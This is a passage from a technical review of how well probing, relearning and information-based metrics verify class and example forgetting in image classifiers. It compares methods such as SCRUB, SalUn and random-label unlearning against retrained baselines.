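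Speed therefore drops out of the result. The pattern of the errors and the size of the features both affect how fast a head learns, but neither matters once a probe has converged. (Weight decay weakens this slightly, because it penalises the larger weights that small features need.)

A full relearning test can also change the encoder, so it may recover information that no linear classifier could find in the frozen features. A new head learns to predict the forgotten class only if its training data include that class. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) also retrained heads on retained images alone. They point out that this test should give 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, whatever the features contain.

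### Class labels and membership

A probe can predict either the class of an image or whether the image belongs to the forget set. These tasks are nearly the same in class forgetting. If the forget set contains every dog, predicting whether an image belongs to it means predicting whether the image shows a dog.

The scores still look different because guessing gives a different score on each test. A probe choosing among ten classes gets about 10% by guessing, while a membership probe tested on equal numbers of forgotten and retained images gets 50%. Yu and colleagues relate the membership score to the geometry of the features. If the forgotten and retained images form two equally common round clouds of standard deviation $\sigma$, with centres a distance $d$ apart, the best linear classifier is right with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This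 probability is 84% when the centres are two standard deviations apart.

In example forgetting, a probe for a class label and a probe for membership in the forget set test different things. If the forget set is 100 dog pictures, a probe for the label "dog" will succeed on most of them even in a network retrained without them, so its success is little evidence that the unlearned model retains anything from those pictures. A membership probe tests more specifically whether the removed pictures share a feature that the other pictures lack.

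Yu and colleagues ran membership probes after removing a random 5% or 10% of the examples in seven datasets. Every model scored close to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network scored 50.8% and 50.9%, and the unlearned networks scored between 48.5% and 50.4%. They conclude that linear probes cannot verify example forgetting.

The result is weaker than it may seem, because the classifier would have scored 50% on the original model too. That model trained on the forgotten and retained examples in the same way, and the choice between them was random, so no classifier could tell them apart on new cases. An unlearning method that changed nothing would therefore pass. Comparing the forgotten examples with similar ones that no model trained on would be more informative. Training may have made the original model represent the forgotten examples differently from these unseen ones, which cannot have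 happened in the retrained model because it never trained on either set.

### What probes found after class forgetting

Gao and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison for class forgetting. They removed one class at a time, covering all ten classes in CIFAR-10 and five in CIFAR-100. They then trained probes on the full training data, including the forgotten class, and scored them on test images. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent. The "class means" column is for a simpler classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average features are nearest to its own.

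| Model | CIFAR-10 output | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-10 class means | CIFAR-100 output | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 47.7 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 | 73.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 3.8 | 73.6 |
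| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 |

(SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. UNSIR trains on noise designed to raise the error on the class, then repairs the damage with retained data. NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SVD removes directions specific to the class from the weights, without any training.)

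On CIFAR-10, the outputs of most of the unlearned networks showed no sign of the forgotten class, but after unlearning with random labels or SalUn, a probe could still recognise it almost as well as in the original network. While a network unlearned airplanes with random labels, its output accuracy on them fell almost to zero within the first few iterations, but probe accuracy stayed high throughout.

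The retrained network's 77.4% is the baseline for the other scores. Random labels and SalUn score about 15 points higher, which suggests that they retained some information. SCRUB scores slightly lower than the baseline, and NegGrad+ and SVD score much lower, so their scores of 62% to 75% are not evidence that anything survived unlearning.

On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored higher than every unlearned network and 10 points higher than the original. Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained networks' scores to transfer. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five related ones, so a network that has never trained on one class has usually trained on the four related ones. When they removed two whole groups, the retrained network's score fell to 60.9%, compared with 75.9% for the original and 72.1% for the network unlearned with random labels. For 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny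 ImageNet, the retrained network scored 30.4%, the original 66.1% and the random-label network 57.8%. Transfer explains these lower scores well, since the retrained networks had fewer related classes to learn from.

Transfer alone does not explain how a network that never trained on a class could do better on it than one that did. Small samples may be part of the explanation. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the measured accuracy of a probe whose true accuracy is 80% would vary by about four points either way from the choice of images alone. Averaging over five classes reduces that error to about two points, but accuracy also varies widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points for the original network. Tiny ImageNet has even fewer test images, with 50 per class.

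The scoring method may also matter. Accuracy on the forgotten class counts the dogs that the probe recognises but ignores the cats that it mistakes for dogs, so a probe that always answered "dog" would score 100%. In a retrained network the retained classes form tight clusters and the unfamiliar class is more spread out, so the probe may assign many doubtful images to the unfamiliar class. The accuracies on the retained classes are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100 the retrained network scored 74.1% and the original 74.5%, a difference of about 44 images, which is small among 9,900 retained test images but large beside the 100 of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 the retrained network scored 3.5 points lower, a difference of about 320 images. Reporting how many retained images the probe puts in the forgotten class would show whether this is happening.

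Pretraining can nearly eliminate the difference in probe accuracy between the original model and one retrained without the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The probe scored 98.2% on the forgotten class in the original model and 97.7% in the retrained one. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, trucks and ships, so the retrained model had very probably learned about the class during pretraining.

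### Three scores for a retrained network

Probe accuracies from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same dataset and architecture. For a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues report 77.4%, Habbati and colleagues 91.8% and Yong and colleagues 45.1%.

One likely reason is that the probes did not all converge. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The retained classes form tight, well-separated clusters that a probe learns quickly, and accuracy on them reached 98.3%. The class that the network never trained on is more scattered and takes longer to learn. Stopping early therefore makes the probe's accuracy on that class too low, and the result partly reflects relearning speed.

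Habbati and colleagues trained their original networks for 182 epochs but their retrained ones for only 40. Shorter training may leave more general features in place, so part of the difference between the original and retrained networks could come from the length of training rather than the forget set. Yong and colleagues tested only one class, airplanes.

A method's position relative to the retrained network was more stable. SCRUB scored close to the retrained network in Gao and colleagues' experiment (74.8% against 77.4%) and in Yong and colleagues' (46.0% against 45.1%). SalUn scored 15 points above the retrained network in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 6 points above it in Habbati and colleagues'.

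### Neural collapse and the misaligned head

If a network's head no longer matches its features, the network can fail completely on a class that a probe easily finds in those features. Gao and colleagues explain this with *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears when training continues after the training error has reached zero. The features of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means spread as far apart as possible, at equal angles. Each row of the head ends up pointing in the same direction as its class's mean, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

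Suppose the $K$ class means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, measured from their common centre, all have length 1, and every pair has the same dot product $s$. The means add up to zero, so taking the dot product of their sum with $\mu_k$ gives $1+(K-1)s=0$, and therefore $s=-1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, $s$ is about $-0.11$.

In the collapsed network, row $k$ of the head is $\mu_k$. Suppose that row is reversed to $-\mu_k$ and everything else, including the features, is unchanged. An image of class $k$ then gets a score of $-1$ from its own row and $-0.11$ from each of the others, so accuracy on the forgotten class is 0%. An image of any other class gets 1 from its own row, 0.11 from the reversed row and $-0.11$ from the rest, so accuracy on the other classes is still 100%.

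Gao and colleagues prove that a common unlearning objective leads to this reversal if the class means stay fixed. The objective lowers the error on the retained classes, raises it on class $k$ and applies weight decay of strength $\rho$. At a minimum its gradient is zero. For the forgotten row $w_k$, this gives

$$\rho\, w_k = -\Big(1-p-\frac{q}{K-1}\Big)\mu_k .$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for images of that class, and $q$ is the probability it gives to class $k$ for any other image. Raising the error on class $k$ pushes row $k$ away from $\mu_k$. The retained classes also push on the row with equal strength, and because the means add up to zero, their combined push lies along $\mu_k$ as well. Once $p$ and $q$ are small, the bracket is positive and row $k$ points directly away from $\mu_k$. The other rows tilt somewhat towards $\mu_k$ and none points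 exactly away from it, so each makes a smaller angle with the forgotten images than row $k$ does. If the network picks the row with the smallest angle, its accuracy on class $k$ is therefore zero.

The proof shows that changing the head is enough, not that methods free to change every layer do only that. To find out, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the direction of each row and the direction of its class mean,

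$$\left\|\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}-\frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\|\mu_k-\mu_G\|}\right\|,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the mean of all the class means. The distance is 0 when the two directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning it had grown for the forgotten class and hardly changed for the others.

Their experiment with unlearning restricted to the last layer covered seven methods. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, all seven had at most 0.01% accuracy on that class and between 93.1% and 94.5% on the other nine. The full versions got between 91.4% and 94.3% on those nine. Fine-tuning on the retain set left 0% accuracy on the forgotten class when restricted to the last layer, compared with 47.7% for the full version. With more classes to forget, restricting unlearning to the last layer sometimes gave worse results. For ten CIFAR-100 classes, NegGrad+ restricted to the last layer got 66.9% on the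 retained classes, compared with 70.8% for the full version.

A misaligned head explains the results of some unlearning methods better than others. After SalUn, classifying by the nearest class mean still gets 93.7% of the forgotten class right, so the cluster is intact and only the head misclassifies it. The same test gets 55.3% right after SCRUB and 52.0% after NegGrad+, close to the retrained network's 47.1%, so these methods changed the features considerably.

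The mismatch can also arise when the head is frozen. Habbati and colleagues froze the head and the last block of layers, then used random-label unlearning to change only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. The features must have moved away from the head's row for that class, but they moved together, since a probe scored 96.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.0% for SalUn and 91.8% for the retrained network.

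### When the probe does the learning

A probe is a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy partly reflects its own ability to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this for language models. They trained probes on ELMo, an early model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options.

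For comparison, a *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same everywhere, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A high value suggests that the probe relies on grammatical information in the features and not on memorisation.

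| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task and more than 20 points better at memorising nonsense. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely hurt its performance on the real task. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective, since a rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. The right amount of weight decay helped too, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently.

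Selectivity can also show a difference that accuracy doesn't. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a version whose layers for combining words had never been trained. Its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer but only 20.6 on the untrained one, apparently because the probe could rely more on recognising individual words there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. The features may also help with the random labels, for example by making each word easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, since the same kind of linear probe got about 76% on the control task with the untrained layers, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),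 a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

The method does not carry over directly to photographs. Words recur, so a probe can memorise the label of "dog" and use it again in a new sentence. A test photograph appears only once, so if every photograph had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new ones. A class probe can't succeed on new images by memorising, but it can still learn the class from the labelled examples using general features. Selectivity would not detect this, because features gained by transfer are real features. The retrained model controls for this possibility.

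Control labels are more useful for membership probes. If the forget set is 100 dog pictures and the retain set has pictures of everything, a probe could find most of the forget set just by recognising dogs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could predict success from a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The paper's control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position as predictive as before but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control. For the dog pictures, the tester would shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" within each class and count only the accuracy above what a probe achieves on the shuffled labels.

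### Linear and nonlinear probes

Most testers use linear probes because they learn less on their own, but these probes miss information that only a curved boundary could separate. Yu and colleagues added a probe with one hidden layer of 128 units to measure how much this matters. Their networks came from vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold part of every example and process it with their own encoder, while another party holds the labels and the head. The parties pass features to each other, so anyone who receives them could train a probe. The table shows membership accuracy in percent after class forgetting.

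| Model | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, nonlinear | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, nonlinear | Chest X-rays, linear | Chest X-rays, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 83.3 | 86.7 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 90.2 | 93.5 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Boundary unlearning | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 94.6 | 92.6 |

(Boundary unlearning shifts the decision boundary so that forgotten images fall into other classes.)

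Yu and colleagues conclude that the linear probe gives a cautious estimate of what the features contain. That is right for a single model, since a nonlinear probe may find more. But across seven datasets and four models, the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one in 18 of 28 comparisons. A network with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear classifier, so these lower scores probably come from overfitting or incomplete training rather than missing information.

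The linear probe can overstate the difference between two models. On CIFAR-10, boundary unlearning scores 4.8 points above the retrained network with the linear probe but only 0.4 points above it with the nonlinear one. The retrained network's features held information about the class that the linear probe had missed, so the 4.8-point gap may only mean that boundary unlearning left the class easier to separate linearly. With the nonlinear probe, the difference grew from 5.1 to 7.2 points on CIFAR-100 and shrank from 16.6 to 11.8 points on the X-rays, where it is large with either probe.

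## Subtracting what a retrained model also reveals

An unlearned network's score on a probing or relearning test means little by itself. Subtracting the retrained network's score on the same test gives the *excess recovery*. Two groups have each built a metric that includes this subtraction. One metric measures how much the features reveal about the forget set, and the other measures how well a new head can restore the forgotten class.

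### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues start from the *mutual information* between a layer's features and a label. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features after layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If one image in ten belongs to the forget set, that uncertainty starts at 0.325 nats, so the mutual information ranges from 0, when the features are useless for predicting $Y$, to 0.325, when they identify every image in the forget set.

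Nobody can calculate this directly for hundreds of features, so they train a *critic* to estimate it. The critic has a network $f$, which turns the features into a list of numbers, and a learned list $g(y)$ for each of the two labels. The dot product of the two lists is the score for pairing an image with a label. For a batch of $K$ images, training maximises a quantity called InfoNCE:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\,f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\,f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)}}.$$

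The critic does well if it scores each image higher with its own label than with the labels of the other images in the batch. With only two labels, the critic is a membership classifier. Its scores define a predicted probability, $q(y\mid z)\propto \pi_y e^{f(z)\cdot g(y)}$, where $\pi_y$ is the share of the batch with label $y$. Each term in the sum equals $\log q(y_k\mid z_k)-\log \pi_{y_k}$, so the estimate, which is their average, equals the uncertainty in the labels minus the critic's average log loss. This is the critic's improvement over guessing from the base rate. If guessing gives a log loss of 0.325 and the critic's is 0.025, the estimate is 0.30 nats.

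Jeon and colleagues build $f$ by copying the architecture of the network's remaining layers, with random initial weights, and adding a linear projection. After the last layer there are no layers left to copy, so $f$ is just the projection and the critic is a linear membership probe.

They estimate the information for the unlearned, retrained and original models (u, r and o). The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) is

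$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\big[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}{\sum_{\ell}\big[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}.$$

The numerator is the unlearned model's excess over the retrained model, and the denominator is the original model's. A score of 1 means that the encoder reveals as much as the original, and 0 means that it reveals as much as a retrained one. A negative score means that it reveals less. Here is an example with invented values for two layers, in nats:

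| Layer | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to last | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Last | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The unlearned model's excess over the retrained model is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 and the original's is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, so the index is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, the unlearned model would seem to have kept 94% of the original's information (0.60 out of 0.64), even though the retrained model, which never trained on the class, has 0.56.

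Positive and negative excesses can cancel in the sum. If the unlearned model had 0.32 at the first of these layers and 0.24 at the last, its excesses would be +0.02 and −0.02, and the index would be 0 even though neither layer matched the retrained model.

### Results for image classifiers

The table gives the index for three tasks. Jeon and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, five ImageNet classes from the larger ResNet-50, and 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18.

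| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes | CIFAR-10, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 | 0.939 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 | 0.861 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 | 0.084 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.671 | 0.102 | −0.069 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.924 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 | 0.322 |
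| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

(Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a useless teacher on the forget set and a good one elsewhere. The gradient ascent here is really NegGrad+.)

*Head distillation*, the six-second edit that changes only the head and does well on output tests, has an index of exactly 1 because it keeps the original encoder. On ImageNet, it took under five minutes and its index was again 1.

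Less contrived methods can also pass an output test and score high on the index. On ImageNet, one method fine-tuned only the last five layers on the retain set. A membership inference attack classified 10.2% of the forgotten images as training data, close to the 9.4% for the retrained network, but the method scored 0.701 on the index.

Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA ("collapse and align"), first trains the encoder to pull retained images of the same class together and push different classes apart. As the retained clusters tighten, the features of the forgotten class fall into them. COLA then attaches a new head and trains the whole network on the retain set. On CIFAR-10 this took 4.9 minutes and left test accuracy at 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network.

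COLA's low scores are less impressive than they look, because the same people designed both the method and the index around the separation of the forgotten class in the features. The scores also don't show that COLA's features resemble a retrained network's, since quite different arrangements of features can hold the same amount of information. In a two-dimensional plot of the retrained network's features, the forgotten class was scattered, whereas COLA deliberately pushes it into the retained clusters.

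For randomly chosen images, membership is nearly unreadable even in the original model, so Jeon and colleagues replace $Y$ with the image's class and use only the forget set. This measures something different, and the ranking of methods changes a lot. From class forgetting to example forgetting, random labelling's score falls from 0.830 to 0.084 and NegGrad+'s rises from 0.334 to 0.924. A good score in class forgetting therefore doesn't predict how well a method will do in example forgetting.

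### Retraining the head on 2% of the data

Jeon and colleagues checked the index with a simpler test. They froze each encoder, attached a head with random weights, and trained the head on a random 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data with the original labels. This sample had 1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class. On test images of that class, the head on the retrained network's encoder reached at most 41% accuracy, while the heads on the encoders from Bad Teacher, SalUn and random labelling all exceeded 82%.

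When Gao and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, it recognised 77% of the class in a retrained network and 92.5% after unlearning with random labels. The gap is therefore about 15 points with all the data, compared with more than 41 points with 2% of it. The two research groups trained their networks and heads differently, which may explain some of this change, but the number of examples probably explains much of it.

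A tight cluster needs few examples to locate, and a scattered one needs many. To see how much this can matter, take a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class centre. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 features. Suppose that the forgotten class's true centre is at distance 1 from a retained class's centre, which the classifier knows exactly, and that the forgotten images vary around their own centre with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. The classifier estimates the forgotten centre from $n$ images, so the squared distance between the estimate and the truth is about $a=512\,\sigma^2/n$. It then recognises a new forgotten image with probability

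$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-a}{2\sigma\sqrt{1+a}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Spread of the forgotten class | 100 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Tight ($\sigma=0.1$) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Scattered ($\sigma=0.5$) | 43% | 83% |

With 100 images, the estimated centre of the scattered class is about 1.13 from the true one, farther than the retained class's centre is. With 5,000 images, the error shrinks to 0.16. The features are the same in both columns, so the retrained network's baseline depends on how much data the tester gives the probe.

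Either amount of probe training data can be used, depending on what the test is meant to measure. A probe trained on little data measures how easily someone could rebuild the class, much as relearning time does, while a probe trained on all the data comes closer to measuring everything a linear classifier could extract. In either case, the probes for the unlearned and retrained networks need to be trained on the same images. Comparing an unlearned network's 82% on little data with the 77% baseline would hide most of the excess.

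### Estimator error and the choice of layers

The index divides one small difference by another, so small errors in the estimates matter. In the invented example, an error of 0.01 nats in one of the unlearned model's values would change the index by 0.125.

The standard deviations that Jeon and colleagues report over five trials are probably too small for the index on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They are mostly around 0.01, which would make the differences between SalUn, NegGrad+ and COLA easily large enough to trust. The plotted information values lie between about 0.30 and 0.45, so the original model's sum over the two layers can exceed the retrained model's by at most 0.30. SalUn's estimate at the last layer had a standard deviation of 0.012, which becomes 0.04 on the index when divided by 0.30. Partial cancellation between the layers could reduce this to about 0.02, but the reported standard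 deviation for SalUn's index is 0.012.

Pretraining makes the problem worse. Jeon and colleagues' vision transformers started from weights pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, which probably leaves only a small gap between the original and retrained models. Dividing by a small gap magnifies errors. For a CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuning on the retain set scored −0.871 (standard deviation 0.141) on the transformer and 0.671 (standard deviation 0.008) on ResNet-18.

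A deeper problem is that the index measures only what a critic of limited size can extract. A network that gives every image different features has, strictly speaking, discarded nothing, because a sufficiently powerful critic could identify the image and therefore its class. With such a critic, all three models would have the same mutual information, and the index would be zero divided by zero. Jeon and colleagues found less information in later layers and attribute this to networks compressing their input, but the critics they used there also have fewer layers. The critic also trains on the forget and retain sets, so it could raise the estimate by memorising individual images. Subtraction removes this error only if the images are equally easy to memorise from both models' features.

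Jeon and colleagues sum over only the last two blocks of layers for ResNet-18, and the last three for ResNet-50 and the transformers. They leave out earlier layers because the original and retrained models barely differ there, so including them would add noise and computing time. This restriction brings the computing time for a ResNet-18 below five minutes.

The index can also miss information kept in layers it doesn't measure. One method keeps the original model's early layers and retrains the last ten from scratch on the retain set. It scored −0.349 on CIFAR-10, but both measured blocks are in the retrained part, so information in the early layers affects the index only if it reaches the later features. The early layers of original and retrained models are similar, so little is probably hidden there, but the score doesn't test this.

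The subtraction also requires a retrained model. Jeon and colleagues suggest that when none is available, another unlearned model can replace it as the reference. If that model's usual index is $s$, every score $x$ becomes

$$\frac{x-s}{1-s}.$$

Using a substitute reference shifts the zero point but cannot change the order of the methods, as long as $s$ is below 1. With the method that scored −0.349 as the reference, SCRUB moves from −0.056 to 0.217 and COLA from 0.010 to 0.266, so both now appear to leave something behind. A substitute reference can therefore be used to rank methods, but not to tell whether any of them has reached the level of retraining.

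### The Relearning Score

The second score builds on Dehghani and colleagues' test, which retrains only the head, using random feature vectors instead of real images. For each retained CIFAR-10 class, they draw vectors until the existing head has assigned 500,000 of them to that class. From these, they select the 500 that the head classifies with the least confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class. They also select the 500 it classifies with the most confidence, which keep the retained label and help preserve accuracy on the retained classes.

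It may seem surprising that random vectors can teach a head anything about horses. A small training step on a synthetic vector $s$, labelled "horse", changes a real horse's score for "horse" relative to its score for a retained class $j$. The change is

$$\eta\,\big(1-p_{\text{horse}}(s)+p_j(s)\big)\,(s\cdot z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $z$ holds the real horse's features, and the $p$'s are the head's probabilities for the synthetic vector. The bracket averaged 1.01 in their check, so on average the score improves if the mean synthetic vector and the mean real horse point in broadly the same direction.

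This describes only one step of training the head, and it leaves out the retained vectors. In the retrained networks, the two means pointed in opposing directions for all ten classes, yet fully training the head restored part of every class.

The *Relearning Score* (RS) combines recovery of the forgotten class with preservation of the others. With test accuracies $A$ between 0 and 1, before and after the head update,

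$$R_f=\max(0,\,A_f^{\text{after}}-A_f^{\text{before}}),\qquad R_r=1-\max(0,\,A_r^{\text{before}}-A_r^{\text{after}}),$$

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

The subscript $f$ stands for the forgotten class and $r$ for the retained ones. The excess score, ΔRS, is the unlearned model's RS minus the RS of a network retrained without the forgotten class.

Suppose the update raises an unlearned network's accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 60% and lowers its retained accuracy from 94% to 90%. Then $R_f=0.60$, $R_r=0.96$ and RS is 0.74. If the same test raises the retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 40% and lowers its retained accuracy from 95% to 92%, its RS is 0.57, so the excess is 0.17.

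The formula shrinks differences in recovery when recovery is already high. With no loss of retained accuracy, a rise in recovery from 0% to 10% adds 0.18 to the score, but a rise from 80% to 90% adds only 0.06. When the retrained network already scores high, an unlearned one can score only slightly higher.

In practice, retrained ResNet-18 networks scored up to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CIFAR-100 across the forgotten classes. When the excess is near zero, transfer from the other classes can explain the whole score, so Dehghani and colleagues don't treat a high RS as evidence of residual structure.

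The penalty for lost accuracy is also mild. In retrained networks on CIFAR-100, the test restored an average of 47% of the forgotten class, or 47 test images, but lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 80.2% to 72.6%, a loss of about 750 correctly classified test images. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from a head that assigns too many ambiguous images to the forgotten class.

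Here are the scores for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The averages come from the ten per-class scores.

| Method | Average RS | Highest RS | Average excess | Highest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.47 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.37 | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| SCRUB | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
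| SalUn | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the highest values to find the worst case. But the highest of ten noisy differences is usually positive even when nothing remains. SCRUB's ten differences have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of zero would be about 0.11 on average, so chance alone could explain SCRUB's 0.12. The excesses for random labels, SalUn and Bad Teacher are far too large and consistent to be explained this way.

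The score also varies with details of the test. For horses, SCRUB scored 0.40 in the per-class results and 0.52 in a separate experiment. When Dehghani and colleagues replaced the head's row for horses with random numbers before the update, SCRUB's score fell to 0.29 and the retrained network's rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Bad Teacher's score was 0.98 either way. Comparing a second retrained network for each class with the first would have shown how large an excess such variation can produce.

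The baseline also depends on the recovery method here. Dehghani and colleagues tried an existing attack that builds a new row for the head from five real images of the class. In retrained CIFAR-10 networks, it restored an average of 10.5% of the class, compared with 32.7% for the synthetic vectors. When they removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the attack with real images restored 8.2% and the synthetic vectors restored nothing. They regard the synthetic-vector method as fragile for several classes, because nothing indicates which forgotten class a random vector should stand for.

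### SCRUB in four studies

SCRUB is a useful test of these measures because its results seem to conflict.

| Measure | Dataset and network | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (Gao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| IDI (Jeon and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.056 | 0 |
| IDI | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.907 | 0 |
| IDI | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.339 | 0 |
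| IDI | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 20 classes | 0.997 | 0 |
| IDI | ImageNet, vision transformer | −0.846 | 0 |
| Average RS (Dehghani and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Feature similarity (Yong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

By the first three measures, one CIFAR-10 class is about as recoverable from a ResNet-18 after SCRUB as after retraining. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong and colleagues used the same dataset and architecture and found that the features of SCRUB-treated networks were far from those of retrained networks, but their own linear probe scored about the same on both.

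These results are compatible because the similarity score measures something else. It is called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), and it compares the kernel matrices of two models, whose entries are the dot products between the features of every pair of images:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator scales the result so that identical matrices score 1. Rotating or doubling all the features leaves the score unchanged. Stretching them in one direction lowers it, even if every class stays equally easy to separate. SCRUB can therefore make airplanes about as hard to recognise as retraining does while arranging the features differently.

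Yong and colleagues also measured the direction in which the average features moved from the original model. On airplanes, SCRUB moved them in almost the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. On the retained classes the similarity was −0.28, compared with 0.54 for a retrained network held out as a check. Much of SCRUB's mismatch with retraining is therefore on images it was supposed to leave alone, which is a flaw in SCRUB but not direct evidence that it kept anything about airplanes.

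They then fine-tuned the networks on five airplane images and counted the epochs until accuracy on airplane test images reached 90%.

| Network | CKA on airplanes | Runs that recovered | Epochs | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
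| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

(SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. POUR-D is designed to change the features as well as the outputs. Amnesiac is an older method that aims mainly at the outputs.)

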